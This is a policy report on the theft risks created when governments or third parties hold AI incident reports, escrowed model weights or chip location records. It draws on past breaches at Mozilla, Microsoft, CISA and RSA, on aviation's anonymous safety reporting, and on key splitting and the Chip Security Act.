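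The state's copy of the report is most sensitive between the third week, when the company writes down the cause, and the tenth, when the last customer has the repair. Before the third week, a thief would learn that something had gone wrong but not how to exploit it. After the tenth, the report mostly describes a weakness that has been fixed, although a rival's model may have the same weakness and its maker may not know. The engineer's ticket was dangerous from the first day, but it would have existed without any reporting law. The risk added by the law depends on how much of the ticket the company copies into its report before the repair is complete.

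The states could keep that risk low. Both state laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its report, so a company could hold back the technical detail until customers are safe. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, and when that information is due will matter as much as what it covers. Signatories to the EU code commit to more than either state law requires. They analyse the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The updates are useful to a regulator because they arrive before the problem is resolved, but that is also when they would be most useful to a thief.

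The example is also more favourable than many real cases will be, because it assumes that a repair exists. Retraining may remove one version of a bad behaviour and leave another. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the flawed version for years, so the sensitive period may have no clear end.

### Two stolen lists of software flaws

Software companies have kept lists of unrepaired flaws for decades, and intruders have gained access to at least two of these lists. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks flaws in a mostly public database but restricts access to the security entries. In September 2015 it disclosed that someone had been reading the restricted entries through the account of a privileged user, who had used the same password on another site that was breached. Mozilla confirmed access dating back to September 2014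 and found signs of access a year earlier.

The intruder opened 185 restricted entries, of which 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had already repaired 43 of those when the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, two stayed open for less than a week after the intruder saw them, five for between one and about five weeks, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla concluded that attackers had used one of the ten to take files from the computers of people visiting a Russian news site. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the rest, though it acknowledged that someone could have. Before announcing the breach, Mozilla repaired every flaw the intruder had seen. It also made privileged users change their passwords and add a second login step, and reduced the number of people with access.

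Less is known about the Microsoft case because the company never described it publicly. Five former employees told Reuters in 2017 that a skilled hacking group had broken into Microsoft's internal database of flaws in early 2013. The database described serious, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products and had little protection beyond a password. In February 2013, Microsoft announced that malicious software had infected a small number of its computers, but it did not mention the database. It is not publicly known how long the intruders had access.

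According to the former employees, Microsoft repaired the flaws within months, separated the database from the rest of its network and tightened the login. It also compared the flaws in the database with those used in later attacks on other organisations. Some matched, but Microsoft decided that the attackers could have learned about them elsewhere. Several of the former employees thought the evidence was too weak for that conclusion. Microsoft's comparison relied on automatic crash reports, and a careful attack may not cause a crash. Its finding of no evidence of use is therefore weaker than it would be in Mozilla's case, where investigators could match a particular flaw to a particular attack.

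Mozilla's figures suggest that most of an old archive is of little use to an attacker. The intrusion was dangerous because of how long it lasted. An attacker with access for a year can read each new flaw as it is reported, rather than only the flaws that are open on the day they copy the database. An authority that receives AI incident reports should therefore worry more about how soon it would notice an intruder than about the size of its archive. The clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House ordered in June 2026 would hold much the same material as these two databases, but for more than one company's products.

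### The chemical security files

The closest precedent for a government collection is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the American online system for reports on hazardous chemicals. Chemical companies had to send their reports to an agency, whereas Mozilla and Microsoft kept their lists for their own use. The files described weak points that owners cannot always repair in a few weeks. According to CISA, the assessments could identify a lack of training or resources. The Record reported that the site security plans covered alarms, barriers and computer defences. The system also held vetting records and users' business contact details.

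The intruder entered on January 23, 2024, through a device for which no patch yet existed. Attackers had been exploiting the device's flaws since early December, and the manufacturer released a patch on January 31, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. CISA, which kept the chemical industry's list of weak points, had known about the problem for weeks. On January 19 it ordered other federal agencies to take protective measures. It later told Grassley that it had rapidly followed its own directive, but the intruder still got in four days after the directive was issued.

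CISA found no sign of theft, though Homeland Security could not rule it out. Investigators found copies of the encryption keys stored in the same system, but CISA said the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder. By April nobody had identified the attacker, although the methods resembled those of state-backed groups. Another CISA system, which held information about critical infrastructure, had been compromised through the same product, and CISA reported no sign of theft there either.

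News reports said more than 100,000 people were affected, while the notice that Grassley published gives 506,191. Both figures are correct. The larger is the department's count of everyone in the vetting records. The smaller is probably the threshold in the legal definition of a major incident, which includes unauthorised access to the personal information of at least 100,000 people.

Each person's record contained a full name and date of birth, and nearly all gave the person's gender. Fewer than half gave citizenship, and fewer than 1%, or about 5,000 at most, held other details such as a passport number. The department rated the risk to the people in the records as moderate. A thief with the plants' security plans could have done more damage, but CISA did not formally warn the companies in writing until June 20, almost five months after it found the intrusion. It had already briefed industry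 groups, and the press had reported the break-in in March, but a plant manager who missed both would not have known that an outsider might have the plan of the site's alarms.

The government had lost its authority to demand any of this when the programme expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA told companies that it could no longer require reports or carry out inspections. The agency blocked their access to the system but kept the files.

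After a vote of 409 to 1, officials had good reason to expect the programme to return, and deleting sixteen years of assessments would have meant starting again. But until the break-in, keeping the files put the plants' information at risk of theft while the programme could do nothing for the plants. A state AI law could end up in the same position if Congress or a court overrides it. The secrecy provisions in SB 53 do not specify what should happen to the reports in that case.

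### Whether fear of leaks keeps developers quiet

Developers who read about these cases could reasonably decide to write down less. An engineer might describe a flaw in conversation rather than in a ticket, or a lawyer might conclude that a borderline event falls just below the threshold. That conclusion is easy to reach under the state laws, which depend heavily on whether an event "materially" increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI. OpenAI's request for a broader law suggests that leaks are not every developer's main fear, but the company had already made its own incident public, so it had less to lose than a company with an undisclosed one.

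A flaw that is kept secret remains unfixed. Other developers may have the same one, customers cannot protect themselves, and an attacker may find it independently, which has become more likely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Secrecy gives less protection when searching for flaws takes little effort. Mozilla's list held 43 severe flaws that could no longer harm users of an up-to-date browser when the intruder saw them, because people had reported them and Mozilla had fixed them.

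The aviation industry learned from a crash that airlines need to share safety warnings. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

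The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report near misses. Because the FAA could suspend their licences, it soon asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip and mail it back as proof of filing, so NASA keeps no record of who filed. Before an account enters the public database, the analysts remove the names of people and companies and generalize or delete dates and times that could identify someone.

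If a pilot unintentionally violates a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. An intruder who copied the database would get very few names, because NASA returns the identifying part of each report to the person who sent it.

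This design protects people from punishment, which solves only part of the problem for AI. The hazards that pilots describe, such as a confusing chart, are seldom much use to an attacker, so NASA can publish the details and withhold the name. Details of an unrepaired flaw in a model are more dangerous to publish because attackers could use them. Names are also harder to hide when only a handful of companies train the most capable models. California must produce a report on "anonymized and aggregated" incidents every year from January 2027, and if there have been only two or three incidents, many readers will be able to guess which company had each one.

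Aviation's method fits employees' reports better. SB 53 protects certain workers who report dangers at their own company, and officials can pass those reports to other agencies under the same rules as the incident reports. If a thief published one, the employee could lose a job or a career. Returning the name after a follow-up call would reduce that risk but not remove it, because when only five people knew about a failure, the employer can work out who reported it from the description alone.

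## Model weights held by a third party

Stolen model weights keep working after the developer changes its passwords and releases a safer model, whereas a stolen report about a flaw loses most of its value once the developer repairs the flaw. The thief can run the weights without any connection to the developer and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Weights lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, and few people would bother to steal GPT-4 now that better models are free to download. The danger may last longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when it is out of date.

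Both leaks that RAND counted came from copies that developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, one of the leading language models of the time, to researchers it had approved. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Meta did not restrict access to the underlying model. About a week later someone posted the complete weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. RAND's less certain case involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither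 case involved escrow, but both developers shared the weights for ordinary reasons and lost control of them through someone they had chosen to trust.

### What escrow would be for

The idea comes from business software, where customers have for decades paid escrow companies to hold the source code of programs they depend on and to release it if the maker goes bankrupt. A hospital that relied on an AI model might want the same protection, but escrow would help it less, because running a leading model also takes specialised software and many expensive chips. Escrow also would not have helped foreign users in June 2026, when Anthropic turned off two models under a US order, because an American custodian could not have released the weights to them either.

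Accident investigation is a better reason for a third party to hold model weights. Investigators would want the exact model that failed, and by the time they arrive the developer may have retrained it, deleted it or closed down. But developers can preserve their own old models, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Investigators would need an outside copy only if they expected the developer to close down or did not trust it to keep the right model.

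Escrow could also prove that the model on sale is the one that testers examined. This doesn't strictly require a third party to hold a copy, since a short fingerprint computed from the weights can show whether two sets match. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) also describes a way to prove a model's test results while keeping its weights private.

Few people have seriously proposed weight escrow. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) came fairly close with a plan for a public trust that would supply training data to developers. To check that a developer was deploying the model it had trained on that data, the trust could send a fingerprint of the weights to the cloud company running the model. If the developer used its own machines, the trust could instead compare the deployed model's answers with those of an encrypted set of weights. However, developers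 sometimes add noise to a model's answers to prevent copying, which would spoil the comparison. Escrow is a small part of this plan, meant to enforce the terms on which the trust supplies data.

The most serious proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had complained about the LLaMA leak. Anyone using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to develop a model would have to give the Energy Department, on request, whatever it needed for its tests, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

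The bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on how the department should store the weights or when it should delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could then hold copies of every leading model with no programme to use them in, much as CISA kept the chemical plants' files after its authority expired. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

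None of the state and EU rules on incident reporting requires developers to deposit their weights. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means. A developer could probably comply while keeping the weights on its own servers.

### A full copy, a locked copy or a visit

The main attraction of escrow is that a custodian with a full copy can test the model, preserve it as evidence or release it without the developer's help. But a thief who breaks into the custodian's systems gets the whole model. RAND advised developers to keep every copy on a small number of closely monitored systems, and depositing a full copy elsewhere goes against that advice.

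The custodian could instead hold an encrypted copy while someone else holds the key, so that a thief would need both. The key is much easier to carry off than the model, since it is typically 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. A leading model takes up terabytes, which RAND counted as an advantage for defenders because they can notice or block such a large transfer. The custodian also has to protect the encrypted copy for as long as the model matters, because re-encrypting it with a new key doesn't stop the old key from opening a copy that was already stolen.

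*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside testers don't need to hold the weights to study a model's inner workings. They can work on site or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies usually give testers much less access, often only letting them ask the model questions and read its answers.

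Governments that distrust each other would need stronger guarantees. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how one country might test another's model. The model would run in a protected area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Both governments would also have to be confident that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips might not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of further research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described a similar technique for audits, but found it unclear how well the technique would stop auditors from taking the weights.

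Inspecting a model without copying it still carries some risk. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and rated the dangers of each kind of access that private testers might receive. They rated the risk of model theft as high where testers can read a model's internals, and medium even where they can only ask it questions, because someone with enough answers can train an imitation. The ratings are rough and leave out government regulators. Inspection also becomes impossible if the developer closes down and wipes its servers.

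### What government testers receive

Government testers in the United States and Britain appear to work mostly without copies of the weights. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed. Staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Computers that handle classified material are normally cut off from the internet, so testing there may require installing the weights on machines run by the government or a contractor. NIST did not say whether any developer had done this.

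*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) has the most detailed public list of what a developer has given government testers. Anthropic gave US and UK testers early versions of its safeguards, several versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses, and live scores from the software that detects dangerous requests. The list does not include model weights. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the UK testers model versions without refusals and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor.

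A thief would value account access to an unguarded model and might do serious harm with it. Giving a third party such access is still much safer than handing over the weights, because the developer can close the account. Documents about known weaknesses, such as incident reports, become less valuable to a thief as the developer fixes those weaknesses.

Another weakness of the British arrangement, which holding a copy of the weights might seem to solve, is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot legally compel companies to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the institute recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Two months later Anthropic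 launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, although American organisations had tested it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It reportedly dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

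A British escrow agent holding last year's models would not have helped the institute test Mythos 5.1. Only a duty to deposit new models before release would have helped, and the institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). Lack of time is often a bigger problem for testers than lack of weights. Charnock and colleagues found that the institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A developer could give testers more time by leaving their account open for longer.

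### How well developers guard their own copies

The added risk of escrow depends partly on how secure the weights already are. RAND's 2024 study defined five classes of attacker and a security level meant to stop each. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, but RAND thought no developer could reach it at the time.

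Level 5 still seems some way off. The team behind the study has since called for a national effort to reach it, in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. The first draft of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Some problems are much more basic. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, but expected developers to cut back on this.

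Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation alone, because it argues that if careful developers held back while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to keep or improve the existing ASL-3 protections for its own models and to fund ambitious research into better ones. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' policies, OpenAI's framework requires extra security during development for any model that OpenAI expects to reach the framework's highest danger category.

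These are plans and promises, not measurements of security, but they make it hard to argue that the developer protects the original so well that any second copy must be the weak point. A custodian that really met level 4 might guard the weights better than the developer does. A second copy would still add risk, because a thief could target either one.

### The Clipper chip and its critics

The best-known dispute about escrow in computing was over keys to private conversations. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a weak check in the system's design let users keep the encryption while defeating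 the government's access. Few people outside government bought phones with the chip, and officials gave up on it within a few years.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites this history in arguing against remote off switches, which Nvidia would have to build into its chips. It describes Clipper as a central weakness that adversaries could exploit. That was a reasonable fear, but nobody is known to have stolen the keys. The flaw Blaze found let users appear to take part in escrow when they had opted out, but it did not expose anyone's calls.

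Weight escrow could fail if nobody checks the deposit when it arrives. The custodian cannot see inside an encrypted file, which might contain the model on sale, an older version or random numbers. Investigators may discover that it is the wrong file only when they open it after an accident.

Blaze was also one of eleven specialists who made the general case against escrowed keys in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that any system giving investigators quick and secret access to keys would be less secure and more expensive than one without it. Such a system would create new ways to reach private messages, give insiders an opportunity for abuse and put valuable keys in one place. They worried most about scale, because millions of users, thousands of companies and many police agencies would have to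 work together, with keys available within hours at any time of day.

Most of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after American and British officials asked for access to encrypted phones and messages. By then, good messaging systems deleted each key soon after use so that a later theft would not expose old messages. Guaranteed access would have ended that practice. *Keys Under Doormats* also asked which countries would get access to a product sold worldwide. It cited the theft of background checks from the Office of Personnel Management, made public a few weeks earlier, to show the danger of relying on a single institution.

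The argument about scale mostly doesn't apply to weights, because only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and a custodian might open a deposit once in several years, with the developer's knowledge. The argument about deleting keys doesn't apply either, because a developer has to keep the weights of any model it is running. Model weights are stored files, and the 1997 paper accepted that businesses have good reasons to keep spare keys to their own stored files.

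The warnings about insiders and concentration also apply to escrowed model weights, as does the question about countries. If the United States required a copy of every leading model, China or India could require one too as a condition of doing business there. Each copy would be another place to steal the model from. Escrowed weights are a single object, while escrowed keys open many people's messages, but stealing the weights would not necessarily do less harm. A stolen key exposes the people who used it, whereas a stolen model could also be used against people with no connection to its developer.

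### What happened when a custodian lost the keys

RSA, an American security company, sold devices called tokens that displayed a new login code every minute. An employee typed the code with a personal PIN. Each token calculated its codes from a secret number stored inside it, and RSA kept copies of those numbers. In March 2011 the company announced that intruders, who had got in with a deceptive email, had stolen data related to the tokens. It did not say at first which data they had taken or how long they had been inside. It told customers that the stolen data would not be enough by itself for a successful direct attack.

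In May, Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor that used the tokens, detected an intruder in its network. RSA confirmed in June that the attacker had used data from the March theft. Lockheed said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer or employee data. About 40 million tokens were in use, and RSA offered replacements. Its parent company recorded a $66 million charge. The director of the National Security Agency later blamed China.

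RSA was right that the thieves needed more than the secret numbers, but they could try to steal the rest from its customers. Keeping the key and the encrypted weights in separate places gives similar protection, and a patient attacker could get past it in the same way, by stealing from one custodian and then the other. The aftermath would be worse, because a developer cannot make a stolen model stop working, whereas RSA's customers could replace their tokens.

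### Splitting the key

Custodians can avoid storing the whole key anywhere. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that, for example, any three of five people can rebuild it. Three points determine a parabola, the curve with the equation *y = k + ax + bx²*. The organiser uses the key as *k*, picks *a* and *b* at random, and gives each custodian one point on the curve. Any three custodians can work out the curve and read off *k*. Two cannot, because a parabola through their points exists for every possible key. (The real method uses a special kind of arithmetic with whole numbers, so that two points give away nothing at all.)

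Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance a year of letting a thief copy what it holds, and that the holders' failures are independent. If the developer and one custodian each hold a full copy, the chance that a thief gets the model is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If five custodians each hold one share of a key, the chance that a thief gets three or more shares is

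10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008%. That is roughly once in 13,000 years, and the thief would still need the encrypted copy.

Custodians can lose what they hold as well as have it stolen, so the table below adds a separate 2% chance a year that each holder destroys or mislays it. The last two rows cover only the key.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief gets the model or key | Yearly chance that nobody can use the model or key |
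|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 2% | 2% |
| Two full copies | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Key split, any three of five shares needed | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Key split, all five shares needed | Less than 0.000001% | 9.6% |

Requiring every share of a key makes theft almost impossible but makes accidents much more likely to lock everyone out. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its online election because it needed key shares from all three trustees and one had lost his. It had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three shares.

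Giving a custodian a full copy of the weights raises the risk of losing them proportionally more for a careful developer than for a careless one. If the developer has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year, adding a custodian with a 2% chance raises the total to 11.8%. If the developer's chance is only 0.5%, the same custodian raises the total to about 2.5%, five times as much.

The 0.008% figure depends on the custodians failing independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same software. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance a year that a flaw in a shared product exposes all five shares at once. The total risk rises to about 0.51%, about 65 times higher. Something similar happened to CISA in 2024, when intruders reached two of its systems through flaws in the same company's devices. Shared staff cause the same problem. If one contractor maintains the computers of three custodians,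 bribing the right employee may be enough for an attacker.

The risk of theft also grows over time, because a thief can steal the three shares in different years and a stolen share stays useful for as long as the key does. Over ten years, each custodian has an 18% chance of losing its share, and the chance that a thief ends up with at least three is 4.6%. If the custodians issue new shares of the same key every year and destroy the old ones, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.08%, because old and new shares do not work together.

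The protection ends when the custodians use the key. To inspect the model, three of them have to combine their shares, usually on one computer, which then holds the complete key. More complex methods can decrypt a file without assembling the key, but they still produce readable weights, because the inspectors need to run them. If the inspection takes two weeks on a computer as vulnerable as any one custodian's, the risk of theft in those two weeks is about 0.08%, ten times the risk of losing three shares in a year. An accident serious enough to open the deposit would probably be in the news, so thieves would know when to attempt a theft.

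## Records of where AI chips are

A thief who copied a register of AI chips would learn about other people's buildings and equipment but, unlike a thief who copied a model's weights, would not get anything they could run. The added risk depends mostly on how much of this information is already public.

Officials want such registers because an exporter knows where it sent a chip but often not where it is a year later. Smugglers usually work through a shell company in Malaysia or another country that can legally import the chips, then relabel them and ship them to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled to China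 in 2024. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means checking which country or area a chip is in. An inspector can visit and count the chips, the owner can sign a statement, or a computer can time how long a chip takes to reply to messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, compared technical methods and found timing the most promising. Satellite navigation is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

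The timing method uses a landmark, which is a server whose position officials already know. The landmark sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key stored inside it, which shows which chip answered. A signed statement of this kind, identifying the chip and describing its state, is called an attestation. The landmark then measures how long the exchange took.

A signal can travel no faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China. An official could therefore confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company isn't in Shenzhen, but couldn't tell whether it is in Malaysia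 or Indonesia.

The chip is nearly always closer than the limit suggests, because cables take detours and computers need time to answer. Each millisecond lost adds 100 km to the limit. Using landmarks closer to the chip narrows the area, and so does adding more landmarks, because the chip has to be inside every circle. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS, a Washington think tank that is sceptical of the whole approach, put the cost of 100 to 500 landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far less than the smuggled chips are worth.

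Estimates of location accuracy differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Achieving that using only the limit on signal speed would require a reply within a third of a millisecond. The CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles when a chip exchanges messages with a dozen or more landmarks. These estimates may be compatible, since CSET's is a best case and the 60-mile figure is a median. Any of these accuracies would be enough to identify the country a chip is in, unless the data centre is close to a border, but not the building.

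The critical secret is the chip's private key, which timing methods depend on, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. The landmarks don't need a copy, because they can check a signature with a matching public key that cannot produce one. An intruder who broke into a landmark would therefore not get the private key, whereas the intruders who broke into RSA in 2011 got the secret numbers of its customers' login tokens because the company had kept them.

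### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia runs the largest known system of this kind, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring the health of a company's chips. A small program on each machine sends readings to an online service, where the operator can see all its machines at once. The program can read the machine's state but cannot change it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relayed a Reuters report that the software could also show which country the chips were in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the software estimates the location from the machines' readings and from signal delays.

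Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was only briefly optional. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, which was reportedly already a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service then covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check on shipments. Few buyers are likely to refuse the software. An executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the company would gladly promise to install it if that helped customers get approval to buy chips.

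Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it covers, or what happens to a neocloud that declines. It is also unclear what share of Nvidia's chips the service covers, though 100,000 is fewer than smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024 alone. The service offers signed attestation only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older H100s can send health readings, but without signed proof of which chip sent them.

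### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The most recent public text appears to be one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would require some form of check on advanced data centre chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could accept:

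- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that controls them or another organisation the department considers reliable
- timed replies to a trusted landmark, using software already on the chip or added to it
- any other method that gives the department "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

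The department would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into effect. Rehman (2026) noted with alarm in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 version had allowed 180 days. The text has also softened since March, when the committee's version required the department to make companies report every failed check. The June version says only that the rule "may" include such a duty.

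For anyone worried about theft, the bill's most important power lets the department keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and require designers, sellers, guards and distributors of exported chips to supply the information. Nobody has such a list today. The bill applies the confidentiality rule from existing export law, which, like the states' exemptions for incident reports, limits public disclosure but does not protect against theft. The bill sets no date for deleting old entries, but it requires the department to ask for public comment on how companies should share the information securely.

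The bill's prospects improved in early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package of chip measures for the first time on December 3. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill, and that congressional leaders could release the combined text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at no more than 65%. The wording on the chip record could change before a vote.

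### What a stolen log would show

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's software collects. Each machine reports its name and internet addresses, the models and serial numbers of its chips, its software versions and when it last restarted. It then sends a stream of readings such as temperature and memory use. The description of the machine has no field for map coordinates, but a public internet address often reveals the operator and the rough area. Customers can also group their machines by data centre, state or country, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

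A thief with a year of these logs could work out how many chips an operator had at each site. If a serial number disappeared from one group of machines and appeared in another, the thief would know roughly when someone had moved the chip. A government record that listed end users would also show who was using the chips, which Nvidia's list of readings does not.

| Fact in a log | What outsiders can often find already | What a thief would gain |
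|---|---|---|
| Where a large data centre is | Satellite images, building permits, company announcements | Very little |
| How many chips it holds | Estimates from its power supply and cooling equipment | Exact counts and models, including small sites in rented halls |
| When chips move | Trade statistics and occasional news reports | A history of individual chips |
| Who operates or uses them | The largest contracts | Smaller operators and, in a government record, end users |
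| What state they are in | Almost nothing | Busy periods, faults and outdated software |

Going by the first row, many fears about these logs look exaggerated for large AI data centres, which are already easy to find. Such a site covers many acres, draws as much power as a city and usually goes through a public planning process. The research group Epoch AI runs a free tracker of the largest ones, built from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates a site's power use partly by counting the cooling units on its roofs and grounds. When the tracker opened in November 2025, it covered only about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Much of the rest is in smaller halls, and a hall with a few racks of AI chips looks the same from above as one that holds a bank's email servers.

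Attackers have already found data centres without using a register of chips. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The strikes interrupted cloud services in the region. No public account suggests that the attackers needed a register to choose their targets. A register could still help an attacker choose between buildings, by showing which one held the most valuable chips or which one a military customer used.

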